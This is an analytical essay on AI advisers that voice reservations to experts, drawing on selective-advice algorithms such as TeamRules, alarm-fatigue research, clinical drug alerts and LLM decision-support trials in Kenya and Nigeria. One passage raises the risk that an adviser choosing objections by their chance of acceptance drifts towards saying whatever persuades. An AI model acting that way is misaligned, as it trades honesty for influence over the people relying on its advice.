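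Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the user's attention. The threshold rises when she is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is more disruptive then, and falls when she is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help does more harm. A doctor in a crowded emergency department is often both concentrating and in a hurry. Better timing can reduce this conflict. LookOut's users spent longer on long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so the program waited longer before offering to help. A prescribing system could likewise wait for the doctor to finish typing, as long as it raises any concern before the patient takes the drug.

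LookOut's questions differ from dissent because an email user knows whether he wants a meeting, so his answer settles the matter. A doctor who has made a mistake usually doesn't know it, and she will sincerely answer yes to "Are you sure?" A question is useful to her mainly if it asks for a fact, as the earlier one about penicillin did. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves. That is sensible for a calendar, but an overconfident doctor might silence the checks she most needs.

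Conversational AI has revived the problem. *Jarvis* (2026), on a spoken assistant for group conversations, notes that speaking can disrupt a group while silence can waste a chance to help, and that turn-taking models predict when an agent could speak but not whether it should. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trains a language model to choose at each turn between a comment and a special silent output. The paper measures restraint as the share of turns requiring silence on which the model stays silent. Even a score of 90 per cent means a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the rate that produced 95 needless objections in the prescription example.

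*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) estimates the value of speaking more directly. It splits one agent's message into pieces, simulates how the conversation would continue if the listening agent interrupted after each piece, and compares how much communication each branch takes and how well the agents perform the task. The listening agent then learns to interrupt where the benefit outweighs any added communication. This works because both agents are programs, which researchers can run many times from the same point. Researchers can't do the same with a doctor to find out what she would have prescribed without a warning.

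### Training an adviser to hold back

For human partners, designers have to estimate the effects of advice from past behaviour. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, start from what they call reconciliation costs, the time and effort that an expert spends on advice that contradicts her own judgement. An expert who has to deal with too many contradictions may ignore good advice or stop using the system. They therefore train an adviser to minimise the loss of the whole team:

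team loss = sum over all cases of [q × (1 if the recommendation is wrong) + α × (1 if it contradicts the human)]

In this formula, q is the chance that the person accepts a contradictory recommendation, and α is the cost of reconciling one, relative to the cost of a wrong decision. An α of 0.1 means that ten contradictions cost as much as one error. At an α of 1, no correction could be worthwhile, and the adviser should stay silent. The equivalent of α in the prescription example was 0.02, since an interruption cost 2 units and an error cost 100.

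Their algorithm, TeamRules, first needs a record of the person's own decisions, her confidence in each, and whether she accepted or rejected advice that contradicted her. A model trained on this record predicts q. TeamRules then generates candidate if-then rules but starts with none in use, so the person decides everything. In each round it picks a case, favouring those that contribute most to the team's loss, and adds or removes a rule. It keeps changes that reduce the loss and occasionally one that does not, so that the search does not settle too early on a mediocre set of rules. The finished adviser gives advice only when one of its rules covers the case and the person is at least 50 per cent likely to accept it.

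The researchers tested it with simulated people on loan, employment and income data and on two artificial datasets. A "rational" person accepted advice where her judgement was weak and rejected it where her judgement was strong, an "irrational" one did the reverse, and a "neutral" one fell in between. The table shows the share of wrong final decisions on the loan data when contradictions carried no penalty. HyRS accounts for the person's past decisions but not for whether she will accept advice, and BRS advises on every case.

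| Simulated person | Alone | TeamRules | HyRS | BRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

Constant advice was slightly the best option for a person who could always tell when to take it, but it nearly doubled the errors of a person who could not. TeamRules gave the irrational person no advice, so it neither helped nor harmed them. HyRS had a lower loss than TeamRules for the rational person on the employment data, so TeamRules was not the best in every setting. When contradictions were penalised, TeamRules generally did better relative to its rivals. Wolczynski and colleagues also built a version that had to advise on every case, and its total loss was never lower than the selective version's.

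The figures in the table assume that TeamRules can predict acceptance perfectly, but it generally still beat HyRS when its predictions were only 60 to 85 per cent accurate, depending on the setting. A more serious worry is the requirement that the person be likely to accept. This avoids useless arguments, but it also keeps the adviser silent when someone is stubborn and wrong, as the captain at Tenerife was. Aviation's two-challenge rule instead requires crew members to repeat a challenge that is ignored.

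The same researchers revised the method two years later. In Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, the 50 per cent requirement gives way to a direct comparison: the adviser speaks only if the expected loss from speaking is lower than the expected loss from silence. If both kinds of error are equally costly, and p is again the chance that the human is wrong, this comes down to

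q·(2p − 1) > α

The chance of acceptance, q, depends on how confident the person and the machine are, not on which of them is right. This makes a and b equal in the speaking rule, so p must always exceed one half. An adviser could usefully speak at a lower p if its partner could tell sound objections from unsound ones.

Unequal losses change this. In one of their simulations, a false diagnosis of heart disease counts as a loss of 1 unit, a missed case counts as 3, and contradictions carry no penalty. The adviser should then question a "no disease" verdict whenever the chance of error exceeds 25 per cent, but a "disease" verdict only above 75 per cent. TeamRules questioned almost only "no disease" verdicts. Its contradictions were right 35 per cent of the time, barely more often than the 34 per cent for an adviser that spoke on every case. Yet TeamRules reduced the loss per patient by 0.122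 units, while the constant adviser reduced it by only 0.002. The total number of errors rose by 18 per cent with TeamRules, because it prevented a few missed diagnoses but added a larger number of false ones, which carry a smaller loss.

Across the simulations, the adviser that always spoke caused the greatest losses, even where it was more accurate than the simulated expert. How well these results apply to real experts depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them. An adviser that chooses its objections partly by how likely they are to be accepted could also drift towards saying whatever persuades. TeamRules limits this danger by stating a confidence equal to the measured precision of the rule it is using.

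*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 online workers each estimated, for 50 criminal defendants, the risk that the defendant would violate the terms of release before trial. Participants gave their own estimate first, just as a human partner makes a decision before an AI voices a reservation about it. A model trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions then determined whether they saw an algorithm's estimate, which they could accept or ignore. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.719 with no advice, 0.770 when they always saw the advice, and 0.781 when the model selected the cases in which they saw it. They scored 0.755 when the advice appeared in a random subset of cases, so withholding it helped only when the cases were well selected. A policy with perfect knowledge of when the algorithm was closer to the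 truth would have scored 0.825.

Selective advice brought a modest gain and changed the kind of error participants made. Participants who received it wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk than those who received constant advice (23 per cent against 38), but they missed more of the defendants who went on to violate their terms (51 per cent against 42). *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar increase in false negatives when an AI withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. An adviser that speaks less may therefore do harm where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, even if it improves the average score.

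### What a false alarm costs later

The speaking rule treats each reservation as if it were the only one. But besides taking up a ward doctor's time, several false alarms in a row may make her pay less attention to the next message, even if it is sound.

The prescription example gives an idea of the size. In the better version, with 40 sound reservations and 19 false alarms, suppose that the false alarms lower a from 0.5 to 0.4 for the next 1,000 orders. The doctors will then correct 16 errors instead of 20, a loss of 400 units, or about 21 for each false alarm. That is ten times the cost of the interruption itself. Calling this later cost k, the rule becomes

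p·a·L > (1 − p)·(b·L + k) + c

When k is 21, the threshold for the firm reservation rises from 31 to 47 per cent. This increase is probably somewhat too large, because a doctor who dismisses more reservations will also give up fewer correct orders.

Noti and Chen found some evidence that frequent advice loses its influence. Among participants who received advice at random moments, those who got it more often followed it less (a correlation of −0.23). Because the timing was random, better-chosen advice cannot explain the difference. Participants adopted 31 per cent of the estimates that differed from their own when they were always given advice, and 74 per cent when the model chose when to give it, but the experiment could not establish how much of that larger gap came from advice being less frequent.

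Sound advice may wear people out too. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate. They withheld advice at random in one group so that any difference in response would come from the selectiveness itself and not from better advice. Among people who considered themselves financial experts, acceptance declined over repeated decisions, and selective advice reduced the decline. The researchers attribute this to the burden of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own. If they are right, k applies to every reservation the human has to think about, including the sound ones.

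People who rated their own expertise low, by contrast, tended to accept less advice from the selective AI than from the one that always gave it, perhaps because they relied on the advice and missed it when it was withheld. The participants rated themselves, so these groups were not necessarily trained professionals and novices. But the result makes a single threshold for a whole hospital harder to defend, since the silence that keeps a consultant willing to listen could make a first-year doctor less willing.

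## How do people respond to machines that warn them often?

The last version of the speaking rule assumed that each false alarm makes people less responsive to the next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and they studied it in aircraft and nuclear power plants long before language models existed. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, mention a 1997 plane crash that happened after control-tower staff had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

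### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

An alarm system informs its user both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Compliance means acting on an alarm as though the danger were real, and reliance means getting on with other work while no alarm sounds. For a perfectly rational user, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence means there is no danger. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

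Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the reading left a safe range. The gauge was hard to read, and it left the safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and three groups heard a voice alert. The first alert was perfect. The second caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 trials when nothing was wrong. The third never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alerts were right on 60 per cent of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

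| Alert | Agreed with a true alarm | Time to respond to a true alarm | Agreed with a correct silence | Agreed when the alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 s | 93% | – |
| Raised false alarms | 93% | 1.69 s | 92% | 35% |
| Missed failures | 100% | 0.37 s | 82% | 5% |

The students who heard false alarms responded to 93 per cent of real failures but took about four times as long as students with a perfect alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even then, they agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Overall, they distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than students who had no alert. The students whose alert missed failures did about as well as those with no alert. They trusted the alert when it sounded, and otherwise watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95 per cent of the failures it missed.

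Misses therefore reduced only reliance, as the rational account predicts, but false alarms reduced both responses. If an alert never misses a failure, people have no reason to watch the gauge while it is silent. Yet even before any alert sounded, the false-alarm group controlled the ball less accurately than the group with the perfect alert, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen a similar effect in simulated drone flights, where frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the instruments and away from their other tasks (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

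One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and so come to regard the whole system as unreliable. This difference could be larger on a ward, where a doctor sees every needless warning but may never learn of an error that the software missed. Another explanation, which has less to do with trust, is that frequent interruptions could disrupt anyone's steering. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts in 80 trials, while the group whose alert missed failures heard only 8. With alerts on nine trials in ten, it also made some sense to look at the gauge early. Each group had only about eight students, and a coloured flash after every trial showed them whether they had been right, which doctors often don't find out.

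Studies of drivers are less consistent about how compliance changes with the false-alarm rate. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received only true warnings of an approaching emergency vehicle moved over faster at the next one than drivers who had received a false warning, but it made no difference whether they had received one false warning or two. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether the system was more reliable or less. The same paper cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed similar at different false-alarm rates, and one in which drivers benefited from false alarms because they had learned to ignore the system and so suffered less when it missed a danger. The cry-wolf effect is real, but there is no general formula for how much a given false-alarm rate reduces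 compliance.

### Drug-interaction alerts

Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. Hussain and colleagues note that hospitals also find it hard to justify disabling an alert, because of safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups.

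The largest body of field evidence concerns drug-interaction alerts, which warn doctors when medicines they prescribe could be harmful together, such as the blood thinner warfarin and ibuprofen. In 34 studies from Asia, Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom, clinicians dismissed 55 to 98 per cent of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled dismissal rate of 79.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55 to 96 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

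Part of this variation may come from how researchers count accepted warnings. Some count only clicks in the alert window. Others search the patient's chart, so a doctor who closes a warning about warfarin but later reduces the dose counts as having accepted it. In three studies that used both methods, Hussain and colleagues found acceptance rates of 18, 26 and 40 per cent from clicks, but 47, 41 and 66 per cent from charts.

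Charts can also reveal dismissals that the computer log missed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) counted an alert as dismissed if the doctor withdrew the order but gave the same patient an identical prescription within 48 hours. Of the 182 alerts in their sample that had apparently led doctors to change an order, at least 155 turned out to be dismissals.

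### When a dismissal is the right response

A high dismissal rate would be alarming if most alerts were sound. Park and colleagues studied an emergency department in Seoul where medication alerts appeared as text beside the order and required no response. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared 382 alerts with the patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3 per cent) to be clinically appropriate.

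| | Doctor changed the order | Doctor kept the order | Response could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert appropriate** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Alert inappropriate** | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The reviewers approved of the doctors' response in 353 cases, or 92 per cent, but a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have done just as well, because 354 of the alerts were inappropriate. The doctors did show some ability to tell good alerts from bad ones. They changed the order after 46 per cent of the appropriate alerts and about 2 per cent of the inappropriate ones, though this means they still dismissed more than half of the appropriate alerts.

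Park and colleagues drew the sample behind the figure of 28 in 382 from 20 kinds of alert that doctors often dismissed, because they expected these to be the least relevant. They left out drug-interaction alerts. The department's software produced 39,286 alerts during the study period, but Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) presents the figure as though it described the whole department. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal before they settled each case by discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the doctors' responses.

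At other hospitals, how often experts approved of doctors dismissing an alert varied with the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that experts judged 63 to 100 per cent of allergy-alert dismissals appropriate. Doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, as the doctor in the amoxicillin example might. For drug-interaction alerts, the range was zero to 95 per cent. Each study set its own criteria, so some of this variation may reflect how strict the reviewers were. All five studies that looked for harm reported that inappropriate dismissals led to more adverse drug events.

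A doctor's stated reason for dismissing an alert can also be misleading. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons given for drug interaction alerts, and reviewers may accept it as appropriate. But Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36 per cent of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

Even alerts that doctors nearly always dismiss may be worth having. Pharmaceutical Press reports an American estimate that alerts on 279,476 prescriptions probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, 49 of them potentially serious. That is about one event for every 700 of these prescriptions. If doctors spent ten seconds on each, preventing one event would take them about two hours, and preventing a potentially serious one about sixteen. Many hospitals would accept that, provided the alerts did not make doctors worse at responding to later ones.

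### Has anyone measured alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high dismissal rates, but researchers have rarely measured it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) checked 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts for explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. Only one review had such criteria, and it used the number of alerts, which measures a suspected cause of fatigue rather than the fatigue itself. Ten of the reviews reported dismissal rates, but only three reported whether the dismissals were appropriate.

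Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. An invented example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts a month, of which 10 are sound. She acts on 8 of the sound ones and dismisses all the other alerts, so her dismissal rate is 92 per cent. If the hospital adds useless rules that raise the total to 300 alerts, and she still acts on 8 of the 10 sound ones, her dismissal rate rises to 97 per cent although her judgement is as good as before. If the alerts stay the same but she acts on only 4 of the sound ones, her dismissal rate rises to 96 per cent, and she may well have alert fatigue.

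The same difficulty affects real data. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two American hospitals, where dismissal rates rose to about 88 per cent over ten years and doctors were more likely to dismiss a repeated alert than a new one. Fatigue could explain this, but the doctors' main reason for dismissing an alert was that it was irrelevant, and someone who dismisses the same warning about the same patient twice may remember their earlier decision. Their dismissal of up to 74 per cent of the alerts that had a strong clinical basis and warned of serious reactions is more worrying.

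Misjudging why people dismiss warnings can lead to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate dismissals but not the highest rate of dismissals overall. Doctors worn out by alerts would probably dismiss every type at a similar rate, so these doctors may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. In that case, stating the danger more clearly could help more than showing fewer alerts.

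The proposed measure is untested, and it would need experts to judge responses consistently over a long period. This seems feasible, because reviewers in most studies have agreed with each other much more than those in Seoul did. Until someone uses the measure, there isn't enough evidence to claim that alert fatigue causes most dismissals, because doctors might have dismissed just as many alerts on their first day. The laboratory results make some fatigue likely, but they don't give a value of k for a hospital.

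### Grading, filtering and redirecting alerts

Hospitals have tried to make alerts more useful by tiering them by severity. The most severe alerts might interrupt the doctor, while minor ones appear at the side of the screen. An AI system in Kenyan clinics uses traffic-light colours for a similar purpose. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, found higher compliance with tiered alerts in hospital prescribing. But the analysis was retrospective, so other differences could explain the result. When Hussain and colleagues compared designs across 39 articles, tiering did not appear to raise acceptance, and neither did requiring a reason for each dismissal or providing a shortcut for correcting the order.

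There is better evidence for removing the less important alerts altogether. Nine Dutch intensive-care units switched in random order to a system that warned only of drug interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations that staff administered fell by 12 per cent after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18). This measure is more useful than a dismissal rate because it records what patients received, though not whether they came to harm. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to selective ones, so the overall result cannot show how much of the benefit came from removing alerts.

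In the review by Hussain and colleagues, the only change that appeared to raise acceptance was matching alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to a pharmacist who could then advise the doctor. They suggest that people may give advice more tactfully than a pop-up does, that delegation saves the doctor some mental effort, and that software has trouble calculating what is relevant. A pharmacist can also discard a poor alert before it reaches the doctor. The evidence is thin, since only four studies in their main comparison sent alerts to pharmacists, on matters such as antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney disease, and the comparison was between different hospitals rather than randomly assigned groups. The pharmacist also has to read the false alarms, and could start responding to fewer alerts as a result.

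## Does an AI that checks clinicians' decisions prevent errors?

Most alerts in the hospital studies came from fixed rules that compare an order with a list of known dangers. A language model can read the whole record of a consultation, including the clinician's free-text notes, so it can flag problems with a diagnosis or a missing test as well as with a drug. Researchers have tried such systems with working clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria, and German radiologists have used a comparable check on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. How much these systems seem to help depends heavily on who judges the result and what that person can see.

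### Building a checker that clinicians would use

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and treat conditions ranging from infant fevers to high blood pressure. In February 2024 Penda added a language model called AI Consult to its medical-record software. Clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button and chose what to get feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own reviewers gave 85 of 100 responses a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 and judged none of them harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Better answers also can't help clinicians who don't ask for them, and a clinician who has overlooked something has no particular reason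 to ask.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes a main field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The accompanying instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practices. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her decision.

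Penda first ran the check when clinicians sent a patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then they had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda then ran the check after each field instead, so clinicians saw objections while they could still change their minds privately. But this created a new fault. Acknowledging a red alert started another check, so the model would assess a section the clinician was still writing and raise a red alert about what was missing. Clinicians could get caught in a loop of these alerts, which the engineers fixed by stopping acknowledgements from starting checks.

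The threshold between colours depended on the wording of the instructions, which included examples of red, yellow and green responses. Penda still had the system give a red alert when vital signs were missing, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Penda made it more lenient about missing details in the patient's history. Each of those alerts was reasonable, but obeying them all would have required clinicians to write notes very differently. Penda also configured the system not to request tests that its clinics could not perform.

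The green tick was added after clinicians were observed using a version that showed nothing when the model found no problem. They waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick shows that the check is over, but clinicians may take it as approval of the whole plan.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched the alerts on for about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran unseen and researchers recorded the alerts it would have shown. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the study was about an AI tool, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results from 1 March onward, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The last two columns are approximate and are derived from the paper's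 estimates of how many visits it takes to avert one error.

| Type of error | Reduction with alerts (95% confidence interval) | Visits with such an error, no alerts | Visits with such an error, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 57% | 49% |

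These reductions are worthwhile, but by the reviewers' standard about half of the treatment plans still contained an error. A checker is also more likely to be right when errors are this common. In the invented prescription example, only 5 per cent of orders were wrong and most reservations were false alarms. At Penda, the reviewers found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits where the last response about treatment was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green, so a clinician who took the green tick as approval would often have been mistaken. The colours also helped to predict errors in diagnosis, but not in tests, where the error rate was close to 30 per cent whatever the colour.

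The alerts alone had little effect. During the first month, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, with almost no difference between clinicians who could see the alerts and those who could not. The 4 per cent reduction in treatment errors could easily have been due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and coached clinicians individually. It also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40 per cent among those who did not.

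This is good evidence that management can change how people respond to a machine's alerts. It is less clear whether clinicians had learned that the alerts were worth reading or only that it was prudent to turn the screen green. Ranking clinicians by how often their decisions meet the software's criteria gives them a reason to abandon sound decisions as well as poor ones. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A colleague with a poor ranking might have prescribed tablets to avoid the alert.

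Clinicians who saw the alerts also triggered fewer of them over time. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45 to 35 per cent in their group, and remained at 45 to 50 per cent in the group without alerts. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes. If so, voicing a reservation can have a later benefit as well as the later drawback represented by k in the speaking rule. Changes to the software can't explain the difference, because the same software checked both groups. Fuller notes could explain part of it, though, because the model reads only what the clinician writes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with alerts and 490 without.

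The alerts helped, but clinicians typically spent longer on a visit with them (16.4 minutes) than without them (13.0 minutes), and the gap grew with the number of checks.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who reviewed the records, and several of its employees are co-authors. Penda ran the project as quality improvement rather than as a formal clinical trial. It assigned clinicians to the two groups by a method that a footnote describes as equivalent to randomising them within each clinic, so the groups should be broadly comparable. However, patients could see whoever was on duty, and one group of clinics accounted for 43 per cent of visits with alerts but only 34 per cent of visits without them. Adjusting for such differences changed the results for diagnosis and treatment very little. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained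 an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Since they did not know which clinicians had the alerts, their disagreement probably obscured the difference between the groups rather than creating it.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than four in ten. Among those it reached, 3.8 per cent in the alert group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

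### A randomised trial of the same tool

A more rigorous test of patients' outcomes followed within days, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

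The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish any effect.

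The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted figure favors it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever software they use, the group with a larger share of its patients at those clinics will look worse.

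| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 failures in 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 failures in 4,000 (2.0%) |

In each clinic the tool reduces failures by a quarter. It looks harmful in the totals only because three-quarters of the patients seen with the tool came from the clinic where failure is common. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The trial's model accounts for it by including a separate underlying failure rate for each clinic and each clinician, then estimating how much the tool raises or lowers that rate.

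The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is fragile. The trial recorded 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, which is very little data for estimating how good each clinician is. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, a gap that is not trivial when each group had only about a hundred failures. They report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

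The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating from the experts were about 70 per cent higher with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Prescribing changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 76 per cent received antibiotics in the AI group and 79 per cent in the control group, and there was no clear difference in whether antibiotics were used correctly. These comparisons involved small numbers, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the earlier study it took three minutes longer with the tool.

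The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and what the clinician did after each one. They considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of 92 per cent. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4 per cent.

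Clinicians acted on at least part of the advice in three cases out of four, but the experts still faulted many of them. Even if the experts faulted every clinician who ignored an alert and every one who followed it completely, they must also have faulted at least 289 of the 573 who followed it in part. Presumably they thought these clinicians should have done the rest of what the model suggested. If so, under-trust was widespread, unlike in the emergency department in Seoul, where reviewers approved of nearly all the dismissals.

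The 92 per cent does not measure precision, however, because advice to take a temperature or explain the warning signs of pneumonia can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician's decision was right. The experts also judged from the record. A clinician who had examined the child and spoken with the mother may have had a good reason for ignoring an alert and no time to write it down.

### When the judge has met the patient

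Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients between them and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker revised it as she saw fit. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch, treated them, and compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. A software error had fixed the order of the plans in the early weeks, so the researchers used only the ratings for the last 491 patients.

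After receiving the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and after 95 per cent of consultations they said that the model had helped them give better care. But the physicians found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero. Slightly fewer plans left out a medicine or an instruction that the patient needed, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

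Physicians from a university and its teaching hospital also rated the plans for 59 of the same patients, working only from the notes. By their ratings, the revision reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63 per cent. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients showed a reduction of 4 points, again indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had picked these patients because the original plan looked especially harmful or because the revision had changed its rating a lot, so the figures don't describe patients in general, but they do compare the two groups of physicians on identical plans.

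Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model recommended more treatment for them, and the academic reviewers rated this advice more favorably than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. Or the physicians who had talked to these patients may have doubted that the patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment or keep it up. The study cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is, the physicians relied on context that was missing from the record.

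The researchers checked the plans against laboratory tests, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with suitable symptoms, whether or not the plans included them. The model's advice led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, with one positive result in each group. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, one of which was positive. In that case, the model's advice was to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. A sound reservation had led to a worse plan, which classifying orders only as "changed" or "unchanged" would have hidden.

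The physicians were also an imperfect standard. Nearly 11 per cent of the patients in the anaemia comparison had an abnormal result, and the physicians, similarly to the health workers, had not ordered the test for most of them. Changing a plan so that it differed more from the physician's therefore sometimes improved it.

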